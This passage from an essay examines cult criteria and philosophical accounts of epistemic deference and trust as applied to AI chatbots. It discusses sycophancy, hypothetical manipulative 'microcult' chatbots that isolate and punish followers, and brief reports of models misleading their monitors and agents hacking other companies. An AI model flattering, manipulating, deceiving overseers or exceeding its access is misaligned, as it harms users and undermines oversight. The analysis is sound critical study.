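Both camps can agree that some conduct is wrong without settling whether brainwashing exists. In 1988, in the case from which the American Psychological Association had withdrawn, the California Supreme Court ruled that two former members could sue the Unification Church for fraud because recruiters had hidden who they were. The court did not have to decide whether Moon was the Messiah. Prosecutors took a similar approach to Keith Raniere, who led the American self-improvement group NXIVM. Hassan notes that they avoided talk of cults and mind control so as not to give the defence an easy target. They charged Raniere with crimes such as sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy, and he was sentenced to 120 years in prison.

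The lists of Lifton, Lalich and Hassan include four kinds of conduct that sociologists can investigate without calling anything a cult. Deception deprives people of the facts they need to decide whether to join. Isolation cuts them off from anyone who might tell them those facts later. Punishing dissent keeps members who have doubts from finding one another, so each may think everyone else is content. Making it hard to leave keeps people in the group after they have stopped believing.

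Strange beliefs are not on this list, and judging groups by them can direct suspicion at the wrong ones. A group that expects a flying saucer to arrive may tell newcomers exactly what it believes, welcome their relatives and wish them well when they leave. A sales company with conventional beliefs may lie about earnings, discourage contact with sceptical friends, humiliate people who ask questions and leave its salespeople in debt when they quit.

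Respectable institutions also do some of these things. Convents restrict contact with the outside world, and armies punish desertion. But a convent normally tells a novice its rules and gives her years to change her mind before she takes final vows. It matters how much of this a group does, how openly it does it, and whether members can appeal to anyone outside the group. People will still disagree about borderline cases, but someone can check the facts in dispute.

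### When the influence comes from a chatbot

All of these lists assume a human leader, and most also assume a group with members. In *Cults Today*, Lalich allows that a cult can be a loose movement with no clear boundary, but still requires a shared commitment to a charismatic leader. A chatbot could have charisma in Weber's sense, but a human leader also has motives. Hassan recommends that expert witnesses use a framework by the law professor Alan Scheflin, which includes considering whether the person exerting influence wanted money, sex, power or something else. With a chatbot, they would have to consider the motives of the company that trained it or of whoever wrote its instructions.

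Other criteria depend on fellow members. A lone user has no peers to imitate, so Lalich's systems of influence are largely absent. People confess a great deal to chatbots, but without a group to shame them for it, although the company may keep what they said. Milieu control also differs, because a chatbot can't open a user's letters or turn away visitors. If a user becomes isolated, it is usually because they have stopped paying attention to the outside world.

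The criteria about language and belief are the easiest to apply to chatbots. A chatbot can supply stock phrases, a doctrine that explains everything, and an interpretation of the user's life that fits the doctrine. Lalich and McLaren say in *Transcendent Belief System* that followers typically come and stay for the beliefs more than for the leader, which suggests that the lack of a human leader may matter less than it seems. A conversation can also become closed to outside criticism when users take their doubts about a chatbot to the same chatbot, because they are then relying on it to assess itself.

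The four kinds of conduct can be adapted as follows.

| Conduct | In a human group | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Recruiters hide the group's name or what it will demand | The chatbot claims powers or discoveries it does not have, or its maker conceals the instructions it follows |
| Isolation | Leaders monitor calls and limit contact with outsiders | The chatbot urges the user to avoid friends, relatives or doctors |
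| Punished dissent | Members who ask questions lose status or face public criticism | The chatbot answers doubts with blame, threats or coldness |
| Costly exit | People who leave lose their family, home or income | The chatbot makes the user feel guilty for going, or the user loses years of records |

A sycophantic chatbot may do none of this. It agrees with whatever the user says, so it does not punish dissent, and the user can close the window at any time. The user can still end up with a fixed false belief. These markers are signs of control, and a person can defer uncritically to a source that does not try to control them.

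### Pollak's microcults

The British psychiatrist Tom Pollak (2026) expects AI to be used for control as well. He begins with pairs of one person and one chatbot, each building a private version of the truth, and calls these private faiths microcults. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly as a belief out of step with a person's community, and Pollak points out that this definition becomes hard to apply if each person's community is a chatbot.

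Pollak is more worried about what he calls the one-to-many microcult. An influencer or preacher releases a chatbot that speaks in their voice, and each follower scans a code and talks to it alone. Pollak thinks sellers may offer "spiralware", models tuned to produce revelations, perhaps with higher prices for deeper truths. Such a model could mix flattery with abuse, showing a follower affection for hours and then, at three in the morning, calling them worthless unless they cut off their family.

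His main argument is that a chatbot could do the labour that coercive control requires. Someone has to watch the victim, remember their weaknesses and choose when to be kind or cruel. A leader who gave each follower half an hour a day could manage about 30 people in 15 hours, and would need lieutenants for the rest. A chatbot could attend to any number of followers at any hour and remember everything they had told it. The control would take place in separate conversations that outsiders can't see, so investigators would have no compound to visit.

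Pollak says that much of this is speculation, and he offers little evidence. He mentions the manifestos that strangers send him and his colleagues, and Robert Edward Grant's chatbot The Architect, which he says has "sort of" realised the one-to-many model. The Architect shows that an influencer can distribute a mystical chatbot to many people, but Pollak cites no case of anyone using one to isolate followers or punish their doubts. The technical part of his argument is stronger, because chatbots already have the memory, availability and personal style he describes.

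He may underestimate how much a controlling group depends on its members. They keep each other company, watch each other and set an example to follow, and they are much of what a person loses by leaving. A follower who deletes a preacher's chatbot keeps their home and job, and no one shuns them. But the joiners Galanter studied had unusually weak ties to other people, and someone with few friends may find it hard to give up a chatbot that is always available, even if they would lose nothing else.

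The conversations may also be less hidden than Pollak fears, because a chatbot's messages can be saved and handed to a relative, a researcher or a court, while a guru's private talks with a disciple usually leave no record. Investigators could pose as followers, tell a preacher's chatbot that they have doubts or want to visit their family, and count how often it discourages them.

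## When deferring to an AI or its developers is reasonable

Nobody has time to think everything through alone, so people cannot avoid uncritical deference that way. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but not all of them. Some evidence would be beyond him however long he tried, because he struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the research behind relativity.

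Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data alone. If people could believe only what they had checked themselves, not even the paper's authors could believe its result.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson can rationally believe something if they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. But the chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He also accepts some grounds for refusing to defer, such as suspecting that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

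A chatbot's claim that a medicine is safe in pregnancy may rest on a clinical trial or on nothing, as with the invented cases that the lawyers cited. The experts Hardwig describes also earn deference through long inquiry, and it is debatable whether a language model answering from its training has inquired into anything. But users don't have to settle that question if they can judge the chatbot by its results.

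### Raz's test and Zagzebski's extension

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for authority, mainly with governments in mind. Under this test, people should accept an authority's directives if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have better than deciding for themselves would. A driver who already wants to get home without a collision does better by obeying traffic lights than by judging each junction herself. A chatbot's budget passes the test if it helps a couple save for the house they want, but not if it steers them towards a loan that mainly benefits the lender.

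Besides being good, an authority must also meet Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate, according to Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, which criticises this requirement. By this standard, an excellent AI that nobody has tested would not yet deserve deference.

Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. Someone might eat better by obeying a neighbour who is a dietitian, but that doesn't give the neighbour a right to demand obedience. This is a fair objection to Raz's theory of government, and it also applies to users who ask a chatbot for permission. Good advice gives them a reason to follow it, but they don't owe the chatbot obedience.

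Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's test to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Lack and colleagues follow her in treating an authority as a source that a person judges more likely to be right than they would be alone. Zagzebski also allows a second version of the test, in which the belief must be more likely to survive the person's own careful reflection. In both versions, the person still has their other reasons but stops counting them, which philosophers call *pre-emption*.

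According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks that even thermometers and satellite navigation can be authorities in this sense, so an AI wouldn't need a mind to be one. She also argues that we should start by trusting other people because their faculties are like ours, and because we normally speak the truth and can presume that they do too. This argument doesn't give us the same reason to start by trusting a chatbot, which learned to talk in a very different way, so our trust in it has to be based on its results.

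### When a person and an AI disagree

Suppose a birdwatcher and an AI app both try to tell willow warblers from chiffchaffs, two small birds that look almost identical. She is right 70% of the time and the app 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 34% of the birds. The app is right and she is wrong about 27% (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true of 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the probability that the app is right is therefore

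0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

If she knows nothing else about the bird, she should accept the app's answer every time. Raz argues for pre-emption on the grounds that someone who merely gives the authority extra weight will still overrule it sometimes, and in those cases will make mistakes at their own higher rate. Zagzebski cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green about three-quarters of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

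But the 79% depends on how accurate the app is for the birds she is looking at. Suppose she travels to a country where the app's accuracy falls to 60% while hers stays at 70%. The app is now right in only 0.18 / 0.46 of their disagreements, or about 39%, so she should keep her own answer. The app may not show her that its accuracy has fallen. Lack and colleagues use the term "fallacy of composition" for inferring from success at a narrow task that an AI is competent more broadly. Here, the fallacy would lead her to keep deferring to the app because it was accurate at home, even though she is now right more often.

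### Lackey's objection

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey (2018) argues that pre-emption leaves people unable to notice an authority's mistakes. If a pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men, they can recognize the claim as outrageous only by drawing on what else they know about men and women. Someone who has set that knowledge aside has no basis for judging the claim.

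Zagzebski replies that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that this patient is just weighing the evidence. She adds that many people never reject an authority this way, because their group has taught them what counts as outrageous. Zagzebski's second test makes this problem worse. It would make the beliefs of cults rational, because the more closed a community is, the more easily its beliefs survive its members' reflection. Members who eventually reject the authority may have little evidence of their own, because they had no reason to collect any.

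Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, concerns experts who exploit this trust. For example, if a doctor passes off abuse as treatment, a patient who has set aside her own sense that something is wrong has lost her best evidence of the abuse. Hexsel defends a narrower form of pre-emption, in which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave them unprotected against such experts.

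Lackey also denies that complete deference gives the best results, because a person would do better to follow an authority except when they know it is wrong. Suppose the birdwatcher hears 20 of 100 birds sing. The two species have very different songs, so she is right about 98% of those 20 and about 63% of the others, which still averages 70% overall. The app uses only photographs and is right about 90% of both groups. If she always follows it, she gets 90 birds right. If she trusts her ears for the 20 singing birds and the app for the rest, she gets about 92 right.

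Lackey is right that total deference wastes what a person knows, but the gain in this example is small and easy to lose. If the birdwatcher also overrules the app on 20 silent birds because she feels sure, her score drops to about 86, lower than if she had always deferred to the app. Most people overrate their own judgement, so they need more than confidence to justify an exception. Hearing the song is a good reason because it gives her evidence that the app lacks. A patient who develops a rash while taking a drug has similar evidence.

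Lackey argues that people should treat every expert as an advisor whose word is one piece of evidence, as jurors do with expert witnesses. Good advisors explain their reasons, listen and answer questions patiently, and Lackey points out that laypeople can recognise these qualities even when they don't know which expert is more reliable. These qualities are a poor guide to a chatbot's reliability, because chatbots are patient and clear whether they are right or wrong. The users who most need an advisor who can tell them they are mistaken may prefer one that listens well and agrees with them.

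### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence that people could use to choose between experts on a subject they don't understand: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as qualifications, signs of bias, and past success. He does not think that this evidence always settles the matter. Some kinds work much less well for judging AI than for judging people.

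#### Arguments

A novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, since many of its premises are facts only experts can assess. Goldman suggests judging how well each expert argues instead. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish can mislead, because a well-coached witness has both. A chatbot has both on every subject and can produce an answer to any objection, so its winning an argument shows little about whether it is right. Its arguments are more useful when users can test the steps themselves, for instance by running code it wrote.

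#### Agreement

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no further evidence that he is right, however many of them there are, because they would have agreed just as readily if he had been wrong.

A sycophantic AI can act as the user's follower. Suppose that the birdwatcher tells a chatbot what she thinks a bird is before she asks. With probability *s* the chatbot echoes her, and otherwise it gives its own answer, which is right 90% of the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by

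[s + 0.9 × (1 − s)] / [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)]

The top line is the chance that the chatbot agrees with her when she is right, and the bottom line is the chance that it agrees when she is wrong. She is right 70% of the time, so the odds that she is right start at 7 to 3.

| Probability of an echo (s) | Agreement multiplies her odds by | Her chance of being right after it agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 95% |
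| 0.5 | 1.73 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 72% |

If a chatbot echoes her nine times in ten, its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that she is right. But in this example, if it contradicts her, the chance that it is right is still 79%, whatever the value of *s*, because it only disagrees when it isn't echoing. A sycophantic chatbot's objections therefore deserve more weight than its praise, and users can get more informative answers by not revealing which answer they hope for.

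Agreement among several AIs is also weak evidence that they are right if they make the same mistakes. Three AIs that are each right 90% of the time will all be wrong on about one question in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but on about one in ten if their errors are identical.

#### Appraisals

Goldman treats degrees and licences as a record of other experts' approval. The nearest equivalent for an AI is a test score, but it is weaker evidence of ability than a person's score, because the AI may lack related skills that a person with the same score would usually have.

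Who designed the test, and how well, also matters. Lack and colleagues cite a review of studies claiming that medical AI matched or surpassed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of the studies were designed in a way that could support that claim. They tested an earlier generation of systems, and AI has improved greatly since, but a badly designed comparison would be no better evidence for a newer system. The most useful tests are run by people the developer does not control, and measure how well the AI does the task someone wants to use it for.

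#### Interests

If two experts disagree and only one has a reason to mislead, a novice should give more weight to the other. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofits, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies need not have lied, since they may have chosen to fund the studies most likely to go well.

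A developer has interests that can affect its chatbot's answers, even though the chatbot itself has no salary or career to protect. Users have the most reason to be careful when the developer could gain from a particular answer, such as a recommendation to buy its own product, and less reason when they ask a chemistry question.

#### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people cannot tell today whether the prediction is true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. If an astronomer is repeatedly right about such things, people can conclude that the astronomer knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a mechanic finds the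 one fault that is keeping a car from running.

This test works as well for AI as for people, since it doesn't depend on how the answers are produced. But it only works where the correct answer later becomes known. Goldman also thinks people can extend their trust in a proven expert to those the expert has trained. Extending trust from one version of an AI to the next is riskier, because the new version can be worse.

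### Two cases of earned trust

Hurricane forecasts meet Goldman's standard almost perfectly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, Google DeepMind's model forecasts a storm three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compares the model with the centre's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as well.

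Forecasters have to commit to a prediction before the storm arrives, and afterwards everyone can see where it went. The model, its rivals and the human forecasters are all scored the same way, so Google can't choose only the successes. The 30% advantage is based on the few storms in part of one season, so it may shrink. Still, people on the coast can reasonably rely on forecasts that draw on the model, even if they don't understand how it works. But the model only forecasts weather, and whether to leave home also depends on the roads, the nearest shelter and perhaps a sick parent in the house.

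It is reasonable to trust a computer-checked proof from an AI that has no track record. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. It concerns how many steps a computer needs to calculate certain quantities, such as the permanent of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. The two are equally hard to calculate for a grid this small. As the grid gets larger, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows only moderately, but the theorem shows that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

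Both proofs have Lean versions, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. A reader has to trust the small part of Lean that does the checking, but not the AI or the company that built it, because the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Someone also has to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean means VP ≠ VNP, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not settle the problem. Experts outside the companies can do this, and it is much less work than checking the proof.

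### The developer's claims about safety and values

Neither record is a reason to believe a developer who says that its model is safe or that the company puts safety before profit. The model's success with storms is evidence only of how well it handles storms, and Lean checked only a theorem in algebra. Anyone who treats these records as evidence about safety makes the same mistake as the birdwatcher who relies on her app in a country whose birds it doesn't cover.

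Claims about safety are also harder to check in either of these ways. Nobody has a definition of "safe" or "honest" precise enough for Lean to verify a model's behaviour in the world. Track records are of limited use because the most serious failures may be rare. If 1,000 tests reveal no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% (by a standard rule, about three divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would fail in 300,000 of them. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but some unreleased models have reportedly misled the people monitoring them.

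A developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else does, but it also chooses what to publish and earns money if people believe it. Outsiders can still defer to developers on some things. A company's statement about how much text its model can read at once is easy to test, and the company would be embarrassed if it were false. An admission that hurts the company, such as OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked into other companies, is also more credible than a reassurance. Warnings that a model is dangerously powerful are harder to interpret, because they also advertise the model.

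The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that aiming for more trust in general makes no sense, because trusting the untrustworthy does harm. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC and later talks, she asks instead how people can judge whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. She doubts that publishing more information is enough, because people can hide a deception in a flood of documents. She thinks it is a better sign when someone has made themselves vulnerable, and she trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it will take them back without asking questions.

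AI developers could accept legal liability for certain harms, or let outside evaluators publish their findings without the company's approval. Neither step would prove that a model was safe, but both would give the company more to lose from a false claim. Developers can also build a record of keeping promises, such as a promise to complete certain tests before each release, which outsiders can check by comparing the test and release dates. Keeping that promise is not evidence that the tests were good enough.

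### A service that resembles a friend

Baier's distinction between trust and reliance explains why trust involves more than success at a task. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she mentions the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours set their clocks by his regular daily walk. They relied on him, but he had never agreed to keep time for them. For Baier, trusting someone means letting them have power over something we care about and counting on their goodwill not to misuse it.

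People can rely on a hurricane model without expecting goodwill from it, as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walk. They are more likely to count on the goodwill of a chatbot that remembers their birthday and asks about their mother. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, calls this a category error because it treats a company's service as a friend. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and technology that make strangers predictable. For example, a friend might deliver a parcel across town out of affection, while the post office does it for payment.

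Schneier warns that a chatbot can be a "double agent", which appears to work for the user but secretly serves the company. If it recommends a hotel, the user can't tell whether the hotel is the best choice or paid for the recommendation. Conversation makes the motive harder to see, because people don't usually look for advertising in a friend's advice. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (April 2026), Schneier blames companies' design decisions for chatbots' flattery, overconfidence and use of the word "I". But the companies may not have intended every result.

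People can trust a pharmacy whose owner they have never met because the law punishes the sale of bad medicine. Schneier wants laws that make AI companies disclose how they train their systems and that limit how far those systems can spy on users or manipulate them. People would then not need to believe that a company cared about them to trust it. Schneier goes too far in saying that corporations are as immoral as they can get away with being, since the people who run them differ and some resist pressure to cut corners, but his case for these laws doesn't depend on that claim.

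Baier suggests that a relationship of trust is flawed if it depends on something that would stop working once both sides knew about it. A patient who learns that a good doctor is paid a salary still trusts the doctor. A user who learned that a companion chatbot was warm because warmth kept people subscribing might trust it less. If so, the user's earlier trust rested on a misunderstanding, even if all the chatbot's advice was sound.

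Not all unquestioning trust is a mistake, however. Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that people can also trust objects, by no longer asking whether the objects will work. Climbers stop worrying about the rope, and people go to the meetings in their online calendar without wondering whether the entries are right. If they kept questioning these things, they could hardly climb or get through a working day.

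A sensible climber inspects a rope before relying on it and stops trusting it if it frays, and people can reasonably treat AI the same way. Someone who has compared a translation program's output with a fluent speaker's work can use it for ordinary letters without doubting every sentence, then check again after an update or before signing a contract. This trust becomes uncritical deference when no evidence would lead the person to question the program again.

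### Moral deference

Many people who would let an AI identify a bird feel uneasy about letting it decide what is right. The philosopher Alison Hills (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Eleanor asks a reliable friend and accepts the friend's answer that it is. She may now have a true belief, but she doesn't understand why it is true. She couldn't explain it to others or work out what it implies about eggs or leather shoes.

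Understanding matters in other subjects too, but most people are content to take an antibiotic without understanding how it works. Zagzebski extends her account to moral and religious authorities, but Baril, in a review of her book, suggests that working out such important beliefs for oneself may be part of living well, which could explain the difference. If Baril is right, someone who let a perfect adviser answer every moral question would lose something even though all the answers were right.

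Deference can still be right when people have reason to distrust their own judgement. Lackey gives the example of someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they weigh the colleague's opinion against their own, they could bring back the prejudice they want to avoid. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa adds that further reflection gives people a chance to rationalise what they already want to do, and that moral advice is useful partly because it stops this. A man about to send his sister a cruel message would be wise to follow a chatbot's advice to wait until morning.

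Someone choosing a moral adviser can't easily tell whom to believe. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whom Lackey quotes, points out that we have no independent check on moral expertise, whereas anyone can check a predicted eclipse by looking up. People who disagree about abortion also disagree about whose moral judgement is good, so each side will choose different experts.

This is a bigger problem for AI than for other subjects. The best of Goldman's five kinds of evidence is mostly missing, and a chatbot's skill at argument and its agreement with the user are poor substitutes. Its moral views also depend on choices its developer made in training, which the user can't check against results. And because one model advises millions of people, a moral mistake it makes could affect far more people than the one family a friend's mistake would affect.

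Chatbots can still help with moral questions. They can supply facts, explain what different traditions teach and mention people whose interests the user has overlooked. Users can also test a verdict for favouritism. Someone who has asked about a quarrel with a flatmate over money can ask again as if they were the flatmate, in a new conversation where the chatbot has no memory of them. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, its verdict is no guide to who was right. Getting the same verdict both times suggests that the chatbot wasn't flattering the user, but it could still be wrong, especially as both descriptions came from the same person.

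Most decisions involve questions of both fact and value. A woman deciding whether her father should move into a care home may reasonably accept a well-tested AI system's estimate of how likely he is to fall if he stays at home. But the estimate doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable so that he can keep his own kitchen and garden, or how much of her own life she owes him. Her father may have views on these questions, and she has better reason to consult him about them than the system.

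## Applying the criteria to real cases

Philosophers ask whether someone has good reason to trust a source, while cult researchers ask how a group treats its members. The answers can differ, so the table combines both sets of criteria into seven questions that an observer can answer from people's behavior.

| Question | Evidence of reasoned trust | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does trust track a record of accuracy? | People can name the source's results on the same task | They cite its fluency, its popularity or its own assurances |
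| Is trust limited by subject? | They follow it on tax and ignore it on marriage | They follow it on everything |
| Does a shown error change it? | They check more, or stop using the source for that task | They explain the error away or blame themselves |
| Can people disagree without penalty? | Critics keep their jobs, friends and standing | Critics face punishment, threats or coldness |
| Are outside sources allowed? | People can consult outsiders and show them the records | Someone discourages outside contact or withholds the records |
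| What does leaving cost? | A little time or money | A home, a livelihood or most of one's friends |
| Who gains? | The person who defers, while the source loses if it is wrong | Mainly the source, even when it is wrong |

The questions about accuracy, subject and error concern a person's reasons for trusting, and bad answers to them indicate uncritical deference. The questions about leaving, disagreement and outside sources concern control. A case resembles a cult only if strong control comes with intense devotion to a leader or idea. Whether someone gains from the trust is weaker evidence, since an honest pharmacist also profits from a sale, but such gain is a reason to look more closely.

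Adding the answers into a score would be a mistake, because someone who ignores every error is deferring uncritically even if they are free to disagree, consult others and leave. The table also leaves out whether the beliefs are strange and whether the person understands how the source works, because trust can be reasonable either way.

### Five verdicts

| Question | Forecaster with a weather model | User who asks permission | Spiralist community | AI company's staff | The Post Office |
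|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks accuracy? | Yes | No | No | On AI, largely | No |
| Limited by subject? | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Changed by errors? | Yes | Unclear | For some | For some | No |
| Free to disagree? | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Disputed | No |
| Outside sources? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many avoid them | Yes, within secrecy rules | Records withheld |
| Cost of leaving | None | Low, but some feel distress | Loss of a companion | Sometimes large | Livelihood and savings |
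| Who gains? | The public and the developer | Unclear | Unclear | Staff and owners | The Post Office |

The forecaster's trust is reasoned because the forecaster can check the model's error after each storm and does not ask it whether a particular family should leave home. This verdict depends on the forecaster's habits as well as the model's record. A colleague who copied the model's track every night without looking at its scores would issue the same forecasts this season, but would keep copying the track after an update that made the model worse.

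A user who asks a chatbot's permission for daily choices is deferring uncritically, at least if they mean it, because no track record could show that a chatbot is good at deciding whether this person should see a friend tonight. The user's submissive manner resembles a follower's, but nobody punishes them for ignoring the answer, and they can still turn to friends and relatives. Titles such as "Master" are weak evidence, since they may be part of a game. Whether the user ever does something the chatbot advised against would be better evidence. Letting a chatbot choose between two dinners is harmless because so little is at stake, but that doesn't justify letting it decide whether to lend a brother £5,000.

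Spiralists believe what a chatbot says about its own inner life, although it has no record of accuracy on the subject, so their deference is mostly uncritical. Some did respond to error, and people most often left after their chatbot told a blatant lie. Members share a strong devotion, but the community has little control over them. No leader gives orders, and members can leave when they stop posting, although some grieve for a lost companion. "New religious movement" therefore describes the community better than "cult" does. A particular forum could still deserve a harsher judgment, for instance if its moderators banned doubters and told members to drop sceptical friends.

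Staff at AI companies have good grounds for trusting their colleagues' view of what AI can do, since they use the models every day and recent results support much of what they expected. They have weaker grounds for believing forecasts of 17% economic growth, or for assuming that their leaders will put safety before profit. Many staff evidently don't make that assumption about their leaders. AI companies do worst on the criteria about leaving and speaking out, since Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI. But ordinary companies also bind staff with shares and confidentiality agreements. On present evidence, AI companies are workplaces with an unusually strong sense of mission, not cults. Proof that a company had dismissed people for raising safety concerns would count heavily against it.

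The Post Office did by far the most harm of the five and showed the least devotion. It passes one test easily, because people consulted Horizon only about accounts, but it fails almost all the others. It punished people who complained, as controlling groups do, but the disaster did not depend on this. Even if managers had been kind to every caller, subpostmasters would still have needed logs that Fujitsu held. Robodebt's averaging would also have produced false debts however politely officials applied it. Neither organisation had a revered leader, a creed or converts, so an inspection that looked for these would have cleared both.

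### Testing people with planted errors

Researchers can measure only some of these answers. They can best measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, because in an experiment they know which advice is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts how often participants follow and override advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

Researchers need all four counts (right and wrong answers, each accepted or overridden) because accuracy alone can hide the difference between a careful user and a careless one. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who accepts every answer also scores 80. A second person accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and overrides 12 of the 20 wrong ones, which also gives a score of 80. Only the second person has some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and only that person would have some protection if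 the AI got worse.

A simple measure of this ability is the share of the AI's right answers a person follows minus the share of its wrong answers they follow. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a perfect user and zero for someone who accepted or rejected everything. In Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, it was about 8 points for people given neither money nor feedback and about 34 for people given both. The weight of advice does not capture this ability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the "switch fraction", the share of answers people change to match the AI's, does not capture it either.

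Planted errors also have limits. The researchers choose how often the AI fails, and participants may assume that a university would not mislead them. Some studies avoid these problems by using the AI's natural mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists one by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public used a language model to work through ten medical scenarios. Natural errors are more realistic, but researchers can't control how many each person sees.

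The method works for the forecaster but hardly works for the user who asks a chatbot for permission to see a friend, because that question has no right answer. Researchers could instead have a chatbot give that user opposite advice on two similar, equally harmless choices. A user who followed the advice both times would be deferring to the chatbot rather than to its reasons.

### What the questionnaires measure

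Asking people how much they trust AI is cheaper than watching them use it, but the answers are harder to interpret. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched and rated interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Its designers had intended it to measure a single quality, but the answers fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust. A person can therefore score high on both, and averaging the two scores would make them look indifferent. For example, they might expect good tax advice from a chatbot but suspect that its maker sells their data.

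Scales of dependence on AI are even less settled. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, nearly all based on surveys, and found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" interchangeably. One study of "reliance" was actually about emotional bonding. The 20-item scale in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, mood changes and negative effects. These matter to a person's health, but someone could have all of them and still spot every wrong answer the AI gives.

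*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* used another scale, which has 22 items and a reliability score of 0.93 out of 1. For one item, students report whether they delegate almost all their academic work to AI because "it performs them faster and better than I do". A student who agrees may be describing the AI accurately. Delegating could still prevent the student from learning, but agreeing with the item does not show whether their confidence in the AI is justified or misplaced. As with Hassan's survey, the high reliability score does not establish what the scale measures.

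These scales also do not show where a problem begins. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes one with eight items and no clinical cut-off. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, found no agreement on which scale to use or where to set a threshold, and regard the scales as research tools that cannot diagnose anyone. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* describes a scale tested on 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore, but even a larger sample would not establish a threshold without independent evidence of which people came to harm.

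#### The Group Psychological Abuse Scale

The Group Psychological Abuse Scale is the best-known attempt to measure the criteria in the cult half of the table. Chambers, Langone and colleagues derived it in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale* (1994) from the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. They kept 28 of 112 statements, seven each on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all characteristic") to 5 ("very characteristic"), so totals run from 28 to 140. A total above the midpoint of 84 suggests the person sees the group as abusive.

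Most of these former members had contacted organisations that warn about cults, and the study didn't include members of ordinary groups for comparison. To respond to some of the statements, people also had to rely on a theory more than on observation. Anyone can report whether members live together, but a person who agrees that the group used mind control may have learned the term after leaving.

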